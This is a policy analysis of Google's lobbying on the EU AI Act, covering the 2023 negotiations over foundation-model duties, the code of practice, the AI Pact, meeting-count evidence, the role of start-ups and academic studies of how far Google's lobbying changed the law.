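Google accepted that foundation models "benefit from risk assessment and mitigation" and named internal red-teaming as one method. It objected to making outside red-teaming compulsory for everyone, arguing in its October paper that the industry had no settled rules on how much access testers should get or how they should report their findings. It also argued that qualified testers were scarce and that those who worked for several competitors might learn the secrets of each.

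The shortage of experts was a serious problem in 2023, and requiring them by law would not have created more. The concern about competitors is weaker, because accountants audit rival firms under confidentiality rules, and the AI Office could have vetted testers and bound them to confidentiality too.

Google also wanted to disclose its red-teaming methods but not the results, arguing that "widely disclosing vulnerabilities" could endanger the public and expose trade secrets. But the presidency wanted the outside testers' results sent to the AI Office, not published. A regulator that saw only the methods would not know whether Google had found any problems.

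Google said it strongly supported the development of watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but wanted their use to remain voluntary. It argued that the technology worked only for some kinds of content and that people could misuse labels. These are reasons to limit a legal duty to what is technically feasible, but they do not justify having no duty.

### The November draft and Walker's speech

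By 28 November, Germany, France and Italy (2023) had called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, and the presidency had rewritten its plan in a second note also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency said its new text contained "only very limited obligations". The text no longer required external red-teaming or independent audits, and companies could now show compliance by following an approved code of practice. It mentioned energy use only as a possible addition to the code.

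The draft did not give Google everything it wanted. It kept a compute threshold, now 10^26 FLOP, and still required a public summary of training content and the marking of AI output. It dropped the separate tier for popular systems, but it presumed that a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market, which could also put the model in the top tier.

On the same day, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the European Business Summit in Brussels that "the race should be for the best AI regulations, not the first AI regulations" (Walker, 2023, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*). He asked for "proportionate, risk-based rules that build on existing regulations" and said that "every agency is going to need to be an AI agency", which was much the same as Google's advice in 2020. He did not mention foundation models, although TRT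 World's *Google urges governments to embrace AI as innovation framework* (2023), a Reuters report, named them as one of the biggest issues in talks due to finish on 6 December. He also did not say that Google was contesting thresholds, outside testing and copyright disclosure.

Walker used computing power as a sign of progress, saying that the amount devoted to AI was doubling every six months, so Europeans could expect AI to "turbocharge scientific discovery". The inference is reasonable for the industry as a whole, although compute is a rough guide to any single model.

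### Google's requests and the final law

The negotiators tightened the rule in the final deal by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the November figure. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that Google had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Gemini Ultra, which the company announced in the week of the deal. By that estimate, Gemini Ultra exceeded the final threshold but would have fallen below the November one, though its business users might have brought it into the tier anyway.

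The table compares Google's requests with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Google's request | The Act as adopted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duties only for high-risk uses | Providers of general-purpose models have duties whatever the use (Articles 53 and 55) | Refused |
| No tier for systems "at scale" | No separate tier, but user numbers can count when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk (Article 51, Annex XIII) | Partly met |
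| Performance tests instead of a compute threshold | Capability is the legal test, but the Act presumes it above 10^25 FLOP (Article 51); the provider can contest the classification (Article 52) | Partly met |
| No compulsory external testing | Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, which can be internal (Article 55, Annex XI) | Met |
| No copyright disclosure | Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Refused |
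| No environmental reporting | Known or estimated energy use goes into technical documentation for the authorities, not the public (Article 53, Annex XI) | Partly met |
| Voluntary content marking | Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, as far as technically feasible (Article 50) | Refused |
| A code of practice drawn up with industry | Industry may take part, but the code explains how to meet binding duties (Article 56) | Partly met |

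Some of these verdicts depend on how one reads Google's requests. Google could reasonably call the compute rule a defeat, because in practice the compute threshold mostly determines which models the rule covers until good benchmarks exist. But the Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks as they develop, which Google had also wanted. On copyright, the final wording at least removed the practical problem with Parliament's version, since a provider now summarises all its training content and does not have to identify the protected works.

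Article 92 also limits the external-testing result. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. These conditions come close to Google's request that access to its systems be "a measure of last resort".

The marking duty is only now taking full effect. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that the provisional deal on this year's amendments would end the grace period for transparency measures on AI-generated content on 2 December 2026.

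### Google signs the code of practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The code came out on 10 July 2025. Companies do not have to sign it, but according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, those that do have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way.

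Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that Google and other large companies had privileged access to the drafting. *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, published by Digital Watch, reports their complaint that civil society groups could often only react with emojis on an online platform. If so, the process was a poor way to consult those groups. However, unequal access does not by itself show which passages Google changed.

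Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, three days before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta was then the only large American technology company to have refused. In a post that Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* attributes to Walker, Google said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but it remained concerned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets.

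Two of these reservations, on copyright and trade secrets, repeat Google's objections from 2023. By signing, however, Google also accepted outside evaluation, which it had opposed that year. Under the code's safety chapter, companies must bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

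## The AI Pact, access to officials and the question of influence

Parts of the final Act match what Google asked for, but this does not prove that its lobbying produced them, since officials may already have shared its view. Google had access when officials met its lobbyists or read its papers, which is fairly easy to document because meetings are recorded in a register. It had influence only if its lobbying changed the text. That is much harder to show, because one has to know what officials would have written otherwise.

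Google sometimes had access to officials without influencing the outcome. According to minutes quoted by Schyns, the Commission told Google that a provider of general-purpose AI could escape some obligations by stating that its system could not be used for high-risk purposes. This worried Google, perhaps because it would have had to turn away high-risk customers to benefit. The 2024 text still included a similar exception.

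Agreement and influence are harder to tell apart. At an event hosted by the think tank Bruegel in Brussels in January 2020, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI needed regulation but that "we don't have to start from scratch" (Fortune, 2020). He also welcomed the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, which he said had "a lot of commonality" with Google's own principles. He may simply have agreed with them, but Google had a seat in the group, and Schyns reports that Google's representative proposed copying a phrase from the company's guidelines into the group's recommendations. If the group adopted the phrase, Google influenced the recommendations, though not necessarily the Act.

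### Pichai's visit of May 2023

On 24 May 2023 Pichai met Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. Breton then announced that they had agreed to develop a voluntary "AI Pact" with other AI developers, because "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable". *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023) reports that the pact was to include "all major" companies from inside and outside Europe, but that its details were still unclear.

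Pichai also met Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice president. In a tweet quoted in PYMNTS's *European Commissioners Say Google CEO Agrees Voluntary AI Rules Needed*, she said the EU needed the Act "as soon as possible" and a voluntary agreement "now". Few organisations get the kind of access Pichai had; he saw three commissioners in one day, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article by the Observatory's Bram Vranken.

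Accounts differ on whose idea the pact was. MLex's *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023) reports that Breton asked Pichai for help. Foo, reporting for Reuters, described the pact as a joint aim of the Commission and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Pichai met Breton "to announce" it. Breton's statement, "Sundar and I agreed", is consistent with all three. Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment, and the Observatory quotes only a general promise to "continue to work with the EU government" and understand its concerns.

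The initiative more likely came from Breton. He told members of Parliament after the meeting that he already had a "common vision" of what the pact could contain, which suggests some preparation. This does not rule out an earlier suggestion from Google.

The Observatory also names the US government as a partner in the pact, but it may have mistaken two schemes for one. Foo reports that the day before, Vestager had announced separate plans for the EU and the United States to agree minimum standards ahead of legislation.

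### A bridge to the law or a substitute for it

The Observatory saw the pact as a return to the self-regulation that Big Tech had wanted from the start. Breton presented it to members of Parliament as an interim measure. The Act might take up to three years to apply in full, and in the meantime companies could follow its "broad outlines", for example by labelling AI systems. He did not present voluntary promises as an alternative to legislation. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement the following month, Breton (2023) argued that regulation gave start-ups the legal certainty they needed.

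The AI Pact probably did little to weaken the Act, contrary to the critics' view. The prospect of a pact did not persuade Parliament to drop binding duties for foundation models, which it adopted only weeks after Pichai's visit. In November, France, Germany and Italy did ask for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. But according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they modelled their proposal on the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 governments had agreed principles for AI developers.

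The AI Pact was also of limited use as an interim measure. The first companies signed on 25 September 2024, sixteen months after the meeting and almost two months after the Act had entered into force. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) lists three core commitments: adopting a strategy for governing the company's use of AI, identifying systems likely to count as high-risk, and teaching staff about AI. Companies could also choose from a longer list of commitments, which included human oversight, better training data, logging and watermarks for AI-generated content.

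Signatories to the AI Pact promised only "best efforts", and the pledges have no legal force. The EU AI Office (2024), the Commission body that drafted the pledges, said in a footnote that requirements for general-purpose models "should not be included", because the codes of practice would mostly cover those. Breton had proposed the pact during the alarm over ChatGPT, yet Google could join it without promising anything about how it tested its most capable models.

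Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* lists Google among the pact's 115 initial signatories, along with Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Meta and the French start-up Mistral AI did not sign. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the Act and might join later. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Apple and X were also absent. The European Commission now lists more than 230 signatories, but Apple, Meta and Mistral are still not among them.

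The pact has since given companies another route to officials. By December 2025 the AI Office had received 105 progress reports, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Signatories also commented on the cost of compliance, and the Commission says that their feedback contributed to its Digital Omnibus proposal, which led to this year's delay to the high-risk duties. The Commission does not single out Google.

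### What the meeting counts measure

Most of the evidence on access comes from the Observatory's counts of meetings. Its counts for Parliament use the meetings that members declared and Parltrack collected. The Observatory counted a meeting as about AI if its title or a related field mentioned the subject in any language, and used public information to sort the lobbyists by type.

| Meetings on AI | Total | With industry and trade associations | With Google |
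|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament, to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| Members of Parliament, 2023 to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | Among the highest, no total given |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 10 (10%) |

The 12 October cut-off applies to the Parliament data. The Observatory published the Commission figures in the same report that autumn but gave no separate cut-off date for them.

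Google had more meetings with members of Parliament than any other lobbyist up to January 2023. The European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18 and Microsoft third with 14. But 551 lobbyists shared the 1,012 meetings, and ten undeclared meetings would erase Google's lead over BEUC. Google stands out more at the Commission, where its ten meetings in 2023 nearly equalled the twelve held with all civil society organisations together.

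Incomplete reporting makes the exact shares unreliable, but it is fairly certain that industry held most of the meetings. Its share would fall to half only if members of Parliament had left out 93 meetings in 2023, all with other groups. The equivalent number for the Commission is 71. Industry's true share in Parliament may well be higher than reported. Members of the European People's Party and Renew accounted for 61 per cent of the industry meetings declared by January 2023 but only 23 per cent of those with civil society, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group declared no meetings of any kind. If members on the right report less diligently, the missing meetings are most likely to be with industry.

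In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave a lower figure for the Commission, 78 per cent of meetings with corporate interests over the whole of 2023, which still meant heavily unequal access. Unless the Observatory had changed its categories, senior officials must have held at least ten more meetings with other groups after the first count.

The meeting counts are weak evidence of influence. Of the 277 meetings in Parliament, 225 took place before the June vote, with a peak of 67 in March, but Parliament then adopted duties that Google opposed. The Observatory still credits the lobbyists with a success, because Parliament had dropped an earlier idea of treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Lobbying may have caused that change, but Axel Voss of the European People's Party had objected that the idea "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at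 all". If enough members agreed with him, that would explain the change just as well.

### Trade associations

Google also lobbied through associations, so counting only its own meetings understates its access. It belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and to DOT Europe, which had held nine meetings with members of Parliament by January 2023. Adding those nine to Google's 28 would overstate Google's access, because DOT Europe also represents other companies.

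Both associations took positions close to Google's. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) describes a letter of 29 September in which CCIA and other associations asked negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and spare general-purpose systems from strict requirements. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), published on 27 November, six associations objected to new copyright rules and to classifying models as "highly capable" by criteria not clearly linked to risk. Google had raised both objections the month before. But the six associations also wanted the Act to create a mechanism for model providers to share information with deployers. This went further than Google, which had argued in 2022 for leaving the high-risk duties with its customers.

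BSA, a software association that signed both texts, is weaker evidence of Google's views. Schyns traces it to Microsoft, which created it in 1988.

### Start-up groups, think tanks and academics

Some groups that speak for small firms take money from large ones. Google sponsors Allied for Startups, as do Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In September 2022 the group signed the BSA letter against the general-purpose AI proposals, although the European Digital SME Alliance had advised small firms not to sign it. Allied for Startups told Schyns that it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would also have fallen under the proposed duties. It says its sponsors have no vote. This answer is reasonable in part, since a start-up that builds its own models has the same interest as Google, but a sponsor can still have influence without a vote if the group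 depends on its money.

Three members of Parliament had earlier complained that groups of this kind, including SME Connect, lobbied on the Digital Services Act in "covert misleading ways". Voss, who was involved with SME Connect, replied that it only brings small firms and large companies together for discussion and takes no position of its own. If so, it gave large companies access without lobbying for them. Schyns found no public follow-up to the complaint.

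Google also had financial ties to people who advised the Commission. Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe while serving on the Commission's expert group. He also worked at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank that received Big Tech funding and later led the study supporting the Commission's impact assessment for the Act. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford professor in the same group, joined Google's short-lived advisory council on responsible AI. Both have said they saw no conflict of interest.

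Funding may affect what researchers choose to study, or companies may fund researchers who already agree with them. Schyns does not identify any advice that Renda or Floridi changed for Google's benefit. The Commission's proposal, which followed their work, included binding duties that Google had advised against.

### The governments and the start-ups

The text softened most in the Council presidency's draft of 28 November 2023. France, Germany and Italy had circulated their joint paper on foundation models ten days earlier.

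The three governments argued that the risks lay in how AI is used, not in the technology itself. According to Agence Europe, they wanted developers of foundation models to publish technical data sheets under a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. This was close to Google's first choice, but the governments' motives differed from Google's. France and Germany hoped to build up their own AI companies, and the light rules they wanted for those companies would also apply to Google.

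Two start-ups had pressed them hard. Mistral was only months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. He had called for more regulation in that job, but at Mistral he argued that the foundation model rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, attended a dinner with President Macron together with Mistral. He later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

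In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobby papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government took up the argument. The Observatory concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales".

The evidence for the start-ups' influence is stronger than the evidence for Google's, because Dust's founder describes the government acting on what he told it. The final law also suited the start-ups better. According to the Observatory, the only models above the compute threshold at the time were OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini Ultra, while Mistral escaped the heaviest duties. Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable". If Google had been the main influence on the deal, one would not expect a threshold that probably covered Google's model and spared a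 competitor's.

Google and its associations were still active in the last fortnight before the deal, when DOT Europe issued its joint statement and Kent Walker spoke in Brussels. But Google may also have relied on Mistral to lobby. The Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved noticed Big Tech's lobbying fade late in the talks because Mistral was doing the "dirty work". Mistral had links to Google, since its chief executive used to work at DeepMind and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was a major investor, but neither link is evidence that Google directed Mistral's lobbying.

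### Washington and the doubts of officials

The US government also lobbied. In a September 2022 non-paper to the Czech presidency, it criticised the definition of AI as too broad and asked lawmakers to distinguish between original developers and the organisations that deploy AI for high-risk purposes. In a second non-paper, in August 2023, it suggested that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. Both non-papers were close to what American companies wanted, and Schyns points out that Schmidt had chaired a US government commission on AI whose members included a Google representative. Google could have influenced the Council indirectly through the US government, but there is no direct evidence that Google persuaded Washington or that Washington persuaded the Council.

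The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, and some governments already wanted to leave it out of the law two months before Google sent the Commission its main paper on the subject. These officials seem to have reached their views independently, but the timing does not clearly prove it, because Google had been lobbying on AI for years by then and may have helped to form those views.

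After the December deal, Fortune (2023) reported that tech lobbyists and rights activists were both dissatisfied. The first lobbyist it cited worked for a think tank that Google helps to fund. The lobbyists' complaints are weak evidence that the industry lost, since lobbyists have good reason to complain about any law that regulators still have to interpret.

### Academic studies of the lobbying

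*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, comes closest to testing these explanations against each other. Wang uses process tracing, reconstructing the decision step by step and checking whether the evidence at each step fits a proposed cause. Wang finds that lawmakers resisted the multinationals until June 2023 and gave way after local start-ups got involved, and attributes the change to the start-ups' better access, more credible information and closer fit with European values.

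The sequence of events supports this conclusion, but the change was less abrupt than Wang suggests, because in 2022 the Council had already postponed its decision on general-purpose AI. The method also relies on participants' written records, so anything Google achieved through unrecorded contacts would be attributed to the start-ups.

Padeiro's master's dissertation at the Lisbon university ISCTE, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), uses interviews with Council policymakers to examine how Google and four other companies lobbied the Council. Interviews can uncover contacts that no register contains. However, Padeiro writes that the study "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying", so it can describe how the companies lobbied but cannot test whether they changed the text.

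The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises research that looked beyond the negotiations. The research analysed news articles and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it depends on what journalists chose to report, and a frequently reported pattern is not necessarily effective at influencing policy.

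CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* covers a study published this August by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón. They compared the Act with the 2019 ethics guidelines and the 2025 code of practice, and concluded that large technology companies are increasingly helping to carry out the rules that bind them. Such a company can affect what a duty means in practice without any change to the law, and counts of meetings from 2023 would not include this kind of influence.
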